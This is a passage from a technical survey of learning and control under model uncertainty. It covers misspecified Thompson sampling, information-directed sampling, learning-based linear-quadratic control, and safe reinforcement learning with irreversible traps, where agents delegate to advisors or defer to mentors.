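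When an agent faces many similar tasks, it can estimate the prior from experience. The news website could explore during some early visits, learn how tastes vary across visitors, and use what it learned as the prior for later visits. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, this worked better when the agent learned how the arms' rewards vary together as well as their averages.

### No true model among the candidates

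More data can correct a poor prior, but they cannot lead the agent to the true model if it isn't among the models the agent considers. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) worked out how Thompson sampling behaves in this situation with two actions and two models. If the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data from each action.

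One of their applications is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose the firm considers two models, neither of which is correct. In the high-demand model, sales are 12 minus the price, so the best price is 6. In the low-demand model, sales are 8 minus the price, so the best price is 4. The table gives the sales each model predicts and two possibilities for actual sales.

| Price | Predicted by high-demand model | Predicted by low-demand model | True sales, customers less price-sensitive | True sales, customers more price-sensitive |
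|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

If customers are less sensitive to price than the firm believes, each model's recommended price produces data that support that model. Charging 6 brings sales of 4.5, which is closer to the high-demand model's prediction of 6 than to the low-demand model's prediction of 2, so the firm becomes more confident in high demand. Charging 4 brings sales of 5.5, which is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 4 than to the high-demand model's prediction of 8, so the firm becomes more confident in low demand. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. Chance early on determines which model the firm comes to believe, and the firm then charges that model's price forever. A price of 6 brings in 27 per period and a price of 4 brings in 22, so a firm that settles on 4 earns 5 less in every later period.

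If customers are more sensitive to price than the firm believes, each price produces evidence against the model under which it is the best choice. Sales at 6 are lower than expected, which suggests low demand, while sales at 4 are higher than expected, which suggests high demand. In this self-defeating case, the firm's beliefs never settle. With the numbers in the table, it charges each price half the time in the long run. The lower price earns 26 per period and the higher one 21, so the firm keeps losing an average of 2.5 per period compared with always charging 4.

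In a third case, one model fits better at both prices, and the firm's beliefs converge on it. The best price under that model may still bring in less revenue than the other price. If true sales were 4.1 at the high price and 7 at the low one, the high-demand model would be closer at both prices, but the firm would settle on the high price and bring in 24.6 instead of 28.

Dai and colleagues point out that the type of outcome depends on the truth and the models, not on the rule for choosing actions. Occasional forced exploration would not get the firm out of the self-confirming case, since the steady stream of supporting data would outweigh a few trials of the other price. A model with fewer assumptions would help more. If the firm tracked its average revenue at each price, without assuming anything about the shape of demand, the truth would be among its candidates and it would find the better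 price. This becomes harder with more prices, because the firm can no longer use what it learns at one price to predict sales at another.

Dai and colleagues expect that with larger sets of models, beliefs will more often settle on one model or fluctuate among a few than fluctuate among all of them. The pricing problem is a theoretical example, but it requires only a wrong slope, not an unusual prior or thousands of dimensions, so this kind of failure is easier to imagine in practice.

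### When less uncertainty works better

Some evidence comes from running agents that combine posterior sampling with neural networks. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a posterior over networks that estimate the value of each action, samples one network and follows it for several steps. The study raised the posterior to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a temperature, not a number of rounds. Temperatures below 1 make the posterior narrower, and at 0 only the most probable network remains.

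In an experiment with five temperatures and 50 runs of each, temperatures below 1 gave better results on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, although a temperature of 1 should work best if the prior and the assumed noise are right. This happened even on the game for which van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned the agent at a temperature of 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of best-fitting networks also did better than the full posterior.

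The remedy for linear bandits was to widen the posterior, but these agents did better with a narrower one. The two results are compatible, because the linear constructions mislead an agent whose samples are too narrow, whereas van der Vaart and colleagues believe their agent's posterior was wrong to begin with. In that case, sampling more widely from it adds bad samples along with useful exploration.

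To test this explanation, they examined the weights of trained networks across 18 simple tasks. The usual prior is a normal distribution, but the trained weights included far more extreme values than it allows. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. Switching to a Laplace prior improved the agent's scores at a temperature of 1 without retuning. A prior learned from networks trained on other tasks improved the scores further and almost closed the gap between high and low temperatures in three of the games. The learned prior made little difference at a temperature of 0, so it seems to have improved the agent's uncertainty and not just its fit to the data.

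Most such agents also assume that the errors in their value estimates are normally distributed. Statistical tests rejected this on all 19 tasks that van der Vaart and colleagues examined, and rejected a logistic distribution as well. With 8,192 errors in each test, even a trivial mismatch could lead to rejection, but the shapes of the error distributions also differed greatly from task to task. Correcting the mismatch did not help. When the agent used error distributions measured from an already trained agent, it failed to learn one game at all and, on the others, scored well below the version with only a learned prior. The more accurate distributions had sharp peaks that made the networks hard to train.

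These experiments show a weakness in how Bayesian agents choose their priors, but the agents did not collapse as they do in the worst-case constructions. They still learned to play, though less well than their designers could have expected from the theory.

### Actions worth taking only for information

In the problem of the 100 doors, a posterior sampler never reads the sign, even with better priors and exact samples. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a similar example for bandits.

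Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that counts the value of information directly. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the expected regret in the current round if the agent chooses its action with probabilities $\pi$. Let $g(\pi)$ be the information it expects to gain about which action is best, measured as the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. Information-directed sampling picks the probabilities that minimise

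$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

An action with high regret can therefore be worthwhile if it is informative enough. With 100 doors and a prize of 1, opening a door has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields 0.056 nats of information on average, because it will almost certainly rule out only that door. Reading the sign has a regret of 1 but yields $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The table shows how the comparison changes as the number of possible doors falls.

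| Doors left | Ratio for opening a door | Ratio for reading the sign | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 0.22 | Read the sign |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.43 | Read the sign |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 | Read the sign |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.91 | Open a door |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.44 | Open a door |

These choices match the Bayes-optimal policy when many episodes remain. With four doors, finding the prize by trial and error wastes 1.5 episodes on average, while using the sign wastes one. With three doors, the two methods waste the same number on average, and with two doors, trial and error wastes fewer.

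The ratio also gives a regret bound. Suppose it never exceeds some number $\Psi$. The agent's total information gain cannot exceed $H_0$, the entropy of its initial beliefs about which action is best. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\Psi\, H_0\, T}.$$

The same argument applies to Thompson sampling if we use Thompson sampling's ratio. Information-directed sampling minimizes the ratio for any given beliefs, so every bound of this kind for Thompson sampling also holds for information-directed sampling.

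In Russo and Van Roy's simulations, information-directed sampling had lower regret than Thompson sampling and optimistic methods, even on standard bandits with no special source of information. They found this surprising for bandits whose arms either succeed or fail, because Thompson sampling's regret grows at the lowest possible long-run rate on those problems. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later connected the rule to the optimisation problem that defines the lowest achievable long-run regret. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) extended it to problems with many states and reported that it often does better than Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically.

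The rule remains less common than Thompson sampling partly because it is harder to compute. The agent has to estimate what each action would reveal, often by approximation. The rule also uses the posterior to calculate both halves of the ratio, so it too can lead to poor choices when the prior or model class is wrong.

Because the rule ignores how much time is left, it would read the sign even in the last episode, when the information is useless. It also looks only one observation ahead. Suppose there are two signs instead of one, and the number of the right door is the difference between the numbers on them. If the numbers are random, each sign alone reveals nothing about the prize. The rule therefore assigns no value to reading the first sign, and never reads either.

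## Controlling a linear system with unknown dynamics

In a bandit problem, an agent that relies on a wrong model loses a limited amount of reward in each round, but in control, a wrong model can make each correction larger than the last, so the system's state grows without limit. The linear-quadratic problem is the standard setting for studying this instability, and it is simple enough to compare three approaches on one task: using the estimated model as if it were correct, designing for a range of models, and sampling a model from the posterior.

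### Feedback gain and stability

The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as an aircraft's pitch and speed, and the controller tries to hold it at zero by choosing an input $u_t$. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the machine. Each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, which penalises both distance from zero and control effort, and the controller should keep the long-run average cost as low as possible. If it knows $A$ and $B$, the best rule has the form $u_t = Kx_t$. The matrix $K$ is the feedback gain, and designers compute it by solving a standard equation, the Riccati equation.

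Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at each step unless the controller acts, and the strength $b$ of the input is unknown:

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t + b\,u_t + w_t.$$

Under the rule $u_t = -kx_t$, each step multiplies the state by $2 - bk$ and then adds noise. The system is stable if this factor is between −1 and 1, or equivalently if $bk$ is between 1 and 3. The state keeps growing if $k$ is too small, and the controller overshoots by more each time if $k$ is too large.

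A fixed $k$ can therefore be stable for a range of positive values of $b$ only if the largest value is less than three times the smallest. For $b$ from 0.6 to 1.4, any $k$ between about 1.67 and 2.14 works. For $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5, $k$ would have to be both above 2 and below 2, so no fixed gain is safe and the controller has to learn more about $b$. The allowed ratio is smaller for a more unstable machine. If the state grew by 10% per step instead of doubling, the largest $b$ could be almost 21 times the smallest, but if it grew fivefold, the ratio would have to stay below 1.5.

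Varying the gain can keep the state under control while the controller learns $b$. Alternating between $k = 1.5$ and $k = 3$ shrinks the state over every two steps for any $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5. Longer cycles work for wider ranges, but only if the largest $b$ is less than nine times the smallest. Learning can be quick, though. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a single input of 10 is enough to estimate $b$ to within about 0.1.

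### Three designs for the same system

Suppose each step costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ and the noise has variance 1. A stable gain then has an average cost of

$$\frac{1+k^2}{1-(2-bk)^2}.$$

The designer's best estimate of $b$ is 1, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. Certainty equivalence uses the gain that would be best if the estimate were right. The robust design uses the fixed gain with the lowest worst-case cost over the range. Posterior sampling draws a value of $b$ and uses the best gain for that value.

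| Design | Gain $k$ | Cost if $b = 0.6$ | Cost if $b = 1$ | Cost if $b = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gain for the true $b$ | varies | 9.6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Certainty equivalence | 1.62 | unstable | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Robust | 2.00 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| Sampled $b = 0.6$ | 2.59 | 9.6 | 11.7 | unstable |
| Sampled $b = 1.4$ | 1.20 | unstable | 6.7 | 2.7 |

Certainty equivalence does better than the robust gain at two of the three values of $b$ but fails at the third. The failure would not be obvious at first, because the state grows by only 3% per step. The robust gain prevents this failure, but its control cost is 18% higher than necessary if the estimate is right.

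A sampled model can produce a gain that is too large or too small. If control effort were not penalized, the best gain would be $2/b$, which cancels the current state in one step. A controller that sampled $b = 0.5$ when the true value was 1 would then use $k = 4$ and multiply the state by −2 at each step, making it about a thousand times larger after ten steps. The large inputs would provide very good data about $b$, so the controller would soon stop drawing values near 0.5, but a real machine might break before then.

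### Stability margins with noisy measurements

These examples assume that the controller measures the state exactly. When measurements are noisy, it has to estimate the state, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with the model's prediction. Applying the best feedback gain to the filter's estimate is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, and it is optimal if the model is correct.

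In continuous time, an optimal controller with exact measurements remains stable as long as the input has more than half the effect the model predicts, with no upper limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers, which work from noisy measurements, have no guaranteed margin for such errors.

The proof is an example with two state variables. Let $q$ be the weight on the state in the cost and $\sigma$ the strength of the disturbances, with measurement noise of strength 1. If the true input is $m$ times as strong as the model predicts, the system can be stable only if

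$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{(2+\sqrt{4+q})(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma})}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 1$, the controller fails if the input is about 6% stronger than expected. With both at 100, it fails with an error of only 0.7%, and increasing them further can make the margin arbitrarily small. Doyle noted that engineers had often increased these settings in the hope of making their controllers less sensitive.

A controller that is optimal for its model may tolerate almost no error in that model, so a close estimate of the dynamics is not always accurate enough. The example does not imply that every LQG controller is fragile, however, and Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

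### How accurate the model has to be

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proposed a robust method that estimates $A$ and $B$ from experiments, bounds the errors in the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, and then designs for those errors. An error in the model acts like an extra disturbance, which the feedback may amplify and return to the system. If $h$ is an upper limit on this amplification and is below 1, the true system is stable and

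$$J(A,B,K) \le \frac{J(\hat A,\hat B,K)}{1-h},$$

where $J$ is the square root of the average cost. The method searches for the controller with the lowest value on the right-hand side. If no controller has $h$ below 1, it reports that the problem has no solution.

In the scalar example, if the estimate of $b$ is 1 and its error is at most $\varepsilon$, a gain of 2 gives $h = 2\varepsilon$. The stability test therefore succeeds for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, which is the true limit for a fixed gain. The bound on average cost is much looser. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it is 125, while the true worst case is 13.9. The method is conservative partly because it lets the model error change from step to step, as a rectangular robust MDP does.

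Dean and colleagues tested the method on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, repeating the procedure 100 times. Even after 60 short experiments, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases, and the user got no warning of the failures. When it stabilised the system, it often outperformed the robust controllers.

A version with one state variable shows how this failure can happen. The state grows by 1% per step without control, and the objective penalizes control effort a thousand times as heavily as the state. If the designer estimates the growth factor as 0.95 instead of 1.01, the state shrinks by itself in the model. The resulting gain is only 0.009, too small to stop the true state from growing.

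Dean and colleagues also tried requiring stability without optimising the cost bound. The resulting controllers performed nearly ten times better than those that minimised the bound, which is consistent with the bound's looseness in the scalar example. Most of the benefit of caution came from ruling out instability, and further caution made performance much worse.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, explained why trusting the estimate works so well once it is accurate. If $\varepsilon$ is the model error, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, while the bound for the robust controller is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The cost curve is flat at the best gain, so a small error in the gain raises the cost very little. In the scalar example with a true $b$ of 1, an estimate of 1.1 raises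 the cost by 2.9% and an estimate of 1.05 raises it by 0.7%. Since the model error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ experiments, a hundred times as much data divides the bound on excess cost by 100 for certainty equivalence and by 10 for the robust method.

Mania and colleagues stress that their theorem, which gives the faster rate, needs a much smaller error to guarantee stability, and they conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. In the scalar example, the robust guarantee on cost applies if the errors in the coefficient 2 and in $b$ are each at most 0.047. A later guarantee for certainty equivalence, from *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020), requires errors below about 0.000014. The certainty-equivalent controller itself tolerates far larger errors. With a true $b$ of 1, any estimate of $b$ between about 0.52 and 1.7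 gives a stable gain. The thresholds in these proofs are therefore a poor guide to when certainty equivalence will fail.

### Why a good controller learns slowly

A controller that keeps learning during operation can improve its model, but it may have to disturb the machine to do so. Its regret after $T$ steps is its total cost minus $T$ times the lowest possible average cost. Simchowitz and Foster proved that the best achievable regret generally grows as

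$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d_u$ is the number of inputs and $d_x$ the number of state variables. Earlier researchers had conjectured that regret could grow only logarithmically, because small mistakes in the gain are so cheap.

The obstacle is that a controller close to the optimum collects uninformative data. Suppose the growth factor $a$ is unknown as well as $b$. If the input is always $-kx_t$, the data determine only $a - bk$. With $k = 1.62$, the systems $(a, b) = (2, 1)$ and $(a, b) = (2.16, 1.1)$ both multiply the state by 0.38. No amount of data collected with this gain can distinguish them, although their best gains differ slightly.

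Adding random noise to the inputs solves the problem, but noise with variance $s$ adds about $Ts$ to the regret over $T$ steps. The squared model error falls to about $1/(Ts)$, so the loss from using a slightly wrong gain totals about $1/s$. The sum of these two terms is smallest when $s = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives a regret of about $2\sqrt{T}$. For a million steps, this is 2,000, leaving out constants. The same calculation with the robust controller's bound gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 20,000 for a million steps. The robust controller may do much better than its bound, so this comparison concerns what researchers can prove.

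Certainty equivalence with added noise thus achieves the best possible rate. Random exploration would have taken exponentially long in the long chains where posterior sampling did well. Random exploration works here because a linear system has the same dynamics in every state, so the controller can learn them without reaching any particular state.

Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm must start with a gain that already stabilises the true system, much as SafeOpt needs a safe starting setting. For $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5, the designer would have no fixed gain known to meet this requirement. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) gives a regret bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ for a safe version of the problem, so safety limits during learning need not worsen the rate.

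### Posterior sampling without a stable start

Posterior sampling explores by changing the gain from sample to sample. *Learning-based Control of Unknown Linear Systems with Thompson Sampling* (Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, 2017) proved that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling grows as $\sqrt{T}$ under certain conditions on the prior. Averaging over the prior makes the analysis easier, as it does in the general proof for posterior sampling.

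Guarantees for each fixed system took longer to prove. The proofs require the controller to sample optimistic models often enough, meaning models whose lowest possible cost is no higher than the true system's. *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2017) proved a regret bound of $T^{2/3}$, which is weaker than $\sqrt{T}$. Sampling more frequently produced optimistic models more often, but the proof added a large amount to the regret bound for every change of gain. *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2018) showed that these changes add only about $\sqrt{T}$ in total, even with a new sample at every step, and so obtained a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for systems with a single state variable.

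Their algorithm needs no stabilising gain at the start, but it does need a known set of admissible systems that contains the true one. It rejects any sampled system that would be unstable under its own best gain. This does not guarantee that the gain chosen for an accepted sample will stabilise the true system. In the scalar example with free control effort, $b = 0.5$ is accepted because $k = 4$ controls that system perfectly, but the same gain would make the true system, with $b = 1$, unstable.

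With several state variables, changing the gain can itself cause instability. Suppose that two gains multiply the state by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Either gain eventually brings the state to zero if the controller keeps using it, but alternating between them can make the state about 16 times larger every two steps.

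*Thompson Sampling Achieves $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin, Lale and colleagues, 2022) extended the $\sqrt{T}$ rate to any number of state variables. Its algorithm, TSAC, keeps each sampled gain for a fixed number of steps so that the state can settle. It also adds noise to every input early on, until the model is accurate enough for all later samples to give stabilising gains. TSAC does not need a stabilising gain at the start, but it needs a known set of stabilisable systems that contains the true one.

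The guarantee holds with high probability for sufficiently long runs, but it allows the state to reach a size of order $(n+d)^{n+d}$ early in the run, where $n$ is the number of state variables and $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 46,656 for $n=4$ and $d=2$. The regret bound generally contains the same factor, although Kargin and colleagues replace it with a much smaller one when the matrix $A + BK$ is invertible for the best gain $K$.

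An experiment compared four algorithms in a simulation of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, with 200 runs of 200 steps each. None of the algorithms started with a stabilising gain.

| Algorithm | Average regret | Average without the worst 10% of runs | Average largest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| StabL (optimistic) | 13,400 | 9,600 | 34 |
| TSAC (sampling with early noise) | 45.8 million | 94,900 | 1,230 |
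| OFULQ (optimistic) | 147 million | 989,000 | 1,620 |
| TS-LQR (Abeille and Lazaric's sampling) | 563 billion | 5.33 million | 62,600 |

TSAC did far better than the earlier sampling method, whose proof covers only systems with one state variable. But the worst tenth of TSAC's runs accounted for 99.8% of its total regret, so its typical result is little reassurance about safety in flight. StabL avoided most of these failures but needed much more computation. Finding the most optimistic model exactly is intractable, so Kargin and colleagues used an approximate search for both optimistic methods.

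Learning can also stop short of the optimum if the agent considers too narrow a range of controllers. In *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025), the bound on average regret falls toward a constant instead of zero. The constant depends partly on how the designer represents the possible control laws, and a better representation can reduce it.

### When prior knowledge changes the rate

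The controller may not need extra noise if the designer knows part of the model. In the original scalar example, the growth factor is known to be 2, so observing $2 - bk$ reveals $b$. If the controller starts with a stabilising gain, regret can then grow logarithmically. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) attributes this difference to whether ordinary operation reveals the best gain, which it can do without revealing the whole model.

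Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, gives a full classification for a broad class of systems with noisy measurements. Regret is bounded if the same control law is best for every model in the family. Otherwise, the rate depends on how quickly the available information disappears as two models' best control laws become more alike. Liu measures this with an exponent $\rho$. If $\rho = 1$, regret grows logarithmically, and if $\rho > 1$, it grows as

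$$T^{\,1-1/\rho}.$$

One of Liu's examples has $\rho = 3/2$, which gives a rate of $T^{1/3}$, and $\rho = 2$ gives the familiar $\sqrt{T}$. A computer can determine the rate before the controller collects any data. The procedure always finishes but may be very slow for large systems.

Liu's controller also removes the need for a gain that stabilises every candidate. It sends short test pulses into the system, uses the response to choose a group of similar models, and starts again if the output or the proposed input becomes too large. Finding a stabilising controller and recovering from wrong choices add at most a logarithmic term to the regret. Because the guarantee is about average cost, the machine must still be able to withstand the wrong choices.

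In some systems, learning is impossible. Liu describes one with a measured variable $z$ and a hidden variable $h$, where

$$h_{t+1} = \theta z_t + u_t + \text{noise}.$$

The hidden variable adds to the cost, but neither $\theta$ nor the input ever affects the measurements. If $\theta$ could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the safest constant rule is to apply no input. When $\theta$ is −1 or 1, this rule costs 0.25 more per step than the best rule. More data would not reduce this loss, so regret grows in proportion to time. Liu proves that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ when the cost depends, with fixed positive weights, only on the measured outputs and the inputs.

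## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most regret bounds assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, but a real agent can wreck a spacecraft or kill a patient. A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does.

### Why experience comes too late

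Kosoy describes two worlds. In the first, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action $b$ leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Suppose an agent doesn't know which world it is in, and its first action is $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is at least $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second. These bounds add up to $T$, so in one of the two worlds the expected regret is at least $T/2$.

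The agent learns which world it is in from the first reward, but by then it is either safe or trapped. Caution does not help it choose, because both actions have the same worst case. Prior beliefs help only if they are correct. An agent that gives the first world a probability of 0.99 will take a, and will be trapped if it is in the second.

Kosoy notes that some analyses divide time into episodes but never reset the agent. They compare it with the best policy from whatever state it has reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call the two-world example the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They point out that an agent in Hell succeeds by this standard, since every action there is equally good. Algorithms with low regret of this kind can therefore be dangerous. According to Kosoy, such algorithms eventually enter every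 trap they encounter if they are designed for sufficiently general environments.

### A one per cent chance of ruin

Suppose action a always gives a reward of 1. With probability 0.99, action b gives a reward of 1.01 forever, and with probability 0.01 it leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The average reward for b is $0.99 \times 1.01 = 0.9999$, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes a. A posterior sampler takes b 99% of the time, because b is best under the model it usually draws.

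A conservative planner's choice depends on how much of the posterior its uncertainty set must cover. Suppose it adds models to the set, most probable first, until they cover more than 95%. The favourable model alone covers 99%, so the planner ignores the trap and takes b. If the set has to cover 99.5%, it includes both models, and the planner takes a. The table shows how these choices change with the chance of a trap and the payoff from b when there is no trap.

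| Chance of trap | Payoff of b without trap | Average for b | Bayes-optimal | Posterior sampling | Worst case over 95% | Worst case over 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.9999 | a | b, 99% of the time | b | a |
| 1% | 2 | 1.98 | b | b, 99% of the time | b | a |
| 0.4% | 1.001 | 0.997 | a | b, 99.6% of the time | b | b |
| 50% | 1.01 | 0.505 | a | b, half the time | a | a |

In the first row, the two actions are almost equal on average, and choosing b loses only 0.0001 per step. In the last row, choosing b loses about half the reward. Neither conservative planner matches the Bayes-optimal choice in every row, because each uses only the trap's probability to decide whether to consider it, and ignores the reward from b.

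The percentages for posterior sampling are for a single draw, and the total risk grows with each further draw. Taking action a reveals nothing about b, so the agent's beliefs stay the same until it tries b. Even if the agent gave the trap a probability of 99%, it would draw the favourable model about once in 100 times, and the probability that it had taken b within 500 draws would be 99.3%. In an ordinary bandit, these repeated chances ensure that the agent never abandons a good arm for lack of evidence, but here they make it almost certain that the agent will eventually make the fatal mistake if b is a trap.

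The Bayes-optimal agent is safer but depends heavily on its prior. In the first row, b is worth taking if the chance of a trap is below about 0.0099, but the agent's estimate is 0.01. A tiny error in the estimate could change the choice, and the agent cannot check the estimate without taking b.

### Delegating unfamiliar actions

Another source of information is someone who already knows which actions are safe. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose an action on its behalf, then observe the choice and its result. The agent considers $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it. Its algorithm is a version of posterior sampling:

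1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, sample one hypothesis.
2. At each step, find an action that is optimal in the long run under that hypothesis.
3. Take the action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still in play. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities of the hypotheses, and drop any whose probability is below a threshold $\eta$.
5. If the sampled hypothesis has been dropped, spend the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegate when there is none.

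Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. The first assumption makes the test in step 3 work, because any action the advisor might take is safe. The second ensures that the agent will eventually see good actions. The advisor can otherwise be incompetent. In a bandit, where every action is safe, even an advisor that chooses at random would satisfy both assumptions, and the agent would learn to do much better than the advisor.

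In the mirror-image worlds, the agent needs to delegate only once. The advisor takes a in the first world and b in the second, so the agent can infer from the advisor's choice which world it is in.

The agent takes longer to learn whether b is a trap when the prior probability of a trap is 1%. Suppose the advisor takes b a tenth of the time if b is good and never if it is a trap, and let $\eta = 0.001$. When the agent samples the hypothesis that b is good, it wants to take b, but it delegates because the advisor would never take b if it were a trap. If b is good, the advisor will take it after ten delegations on average. If b is a trap, the agent will drop the favourable hypothesis after seeing the advisor take a about 110 times. With $\eta = 0.02$, however, the agent would drop the trap hypothesis at its first update and then take b without delegating.

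Each delegation is informative because the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do. It yields at least about $\eta\varepsilon$ nats of information on average, and the agent starts with only $\ln N$ nats of uncertainty, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

With ten hypotheses, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 2,300. A higher threshold means fewer delegations but a greater risk of dropping the true hypothesis. That risk is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% here.

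Kosoy balances these effects by choosing $\eta$ and the length of the intervals according to the effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The total regret then grows no faster than $h^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations, with high probability, no faster than $h^{1/4}$. If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the limit on regret grows 1,000-fold and the limit on delegations 10-fold. As the horizon grows, the agent therefore loses less per step and needs help on a smaller share of steps, even though the world contains traps.

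The guarantee takes effect only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Kosoy's formula limits the loss to a tenth of the possible reward only when the horizon approaches 300 billion steps. That figure already makes the most favourable assumption about the loss from recoverable errors, and it leaves out an unspecified constant. Like the early bounds for posterior sampling, the formula probably greatly overstates the regret. The guarantee also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

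### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the requirement of finitely many states. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, which can be infinite, and a model can depend on everything that has happened so far. It builds its set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ as in the example above, to cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case, whose value is

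$$Y = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu(\pi).$$

Values are on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who chooses the action. To decide when, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates $X$, the value of the sampled mentor's policy in the sampled world. It defers if

$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0,$$

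where $Z$ is a positive random number, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If $Y$ is 0.5 and $X$ is 0.9, it defers with probability 0.2.

In the 1% example with $\beta = 0.995$, the agent takes a, which is worth 0.990 once the rewards are rescaled. A mentor who takes b in the favourable world would get 1. The gap is about 0.01, so the agent defers at most about once in 200 steps. If the mentor then takes b and receives the higher reward, the agent can rule out the trap and switch to b. If the mentor always takes a, the agent learns that the mentor avoids b and defers less often.

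Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, assuming that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models:

- The value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.
- The probability of deferring tends to zero.
- A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event, meaning one that has not happened before.

The last result applies even if nobody has described the event to the agent or could recognise it. It covers any event $E$ that a program could detect within the limits on time and memory that define the agent's class of models. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

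$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world $\mu$. To define $c_E$, Cohen and Hutter imagine a doomsday twin of the true world. The twin is identical to it until $E$ happens, after which it gives no reward ever again. The number $c_E$ is the twin's prior probability divided by the true world's.

The proof uses the fact that no data can distinguish the twins before $E$ happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. The true world's probability is also unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value. For example, the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of that value is at most 1%. So if $\beta$ is high enough, the doomsday twin stays in the agent's set, and any plan that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the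 mentor.

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent therefore becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, provided a program can detect such actions within the same limits. But the agent can still do better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

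### Setting caution before the danger is known

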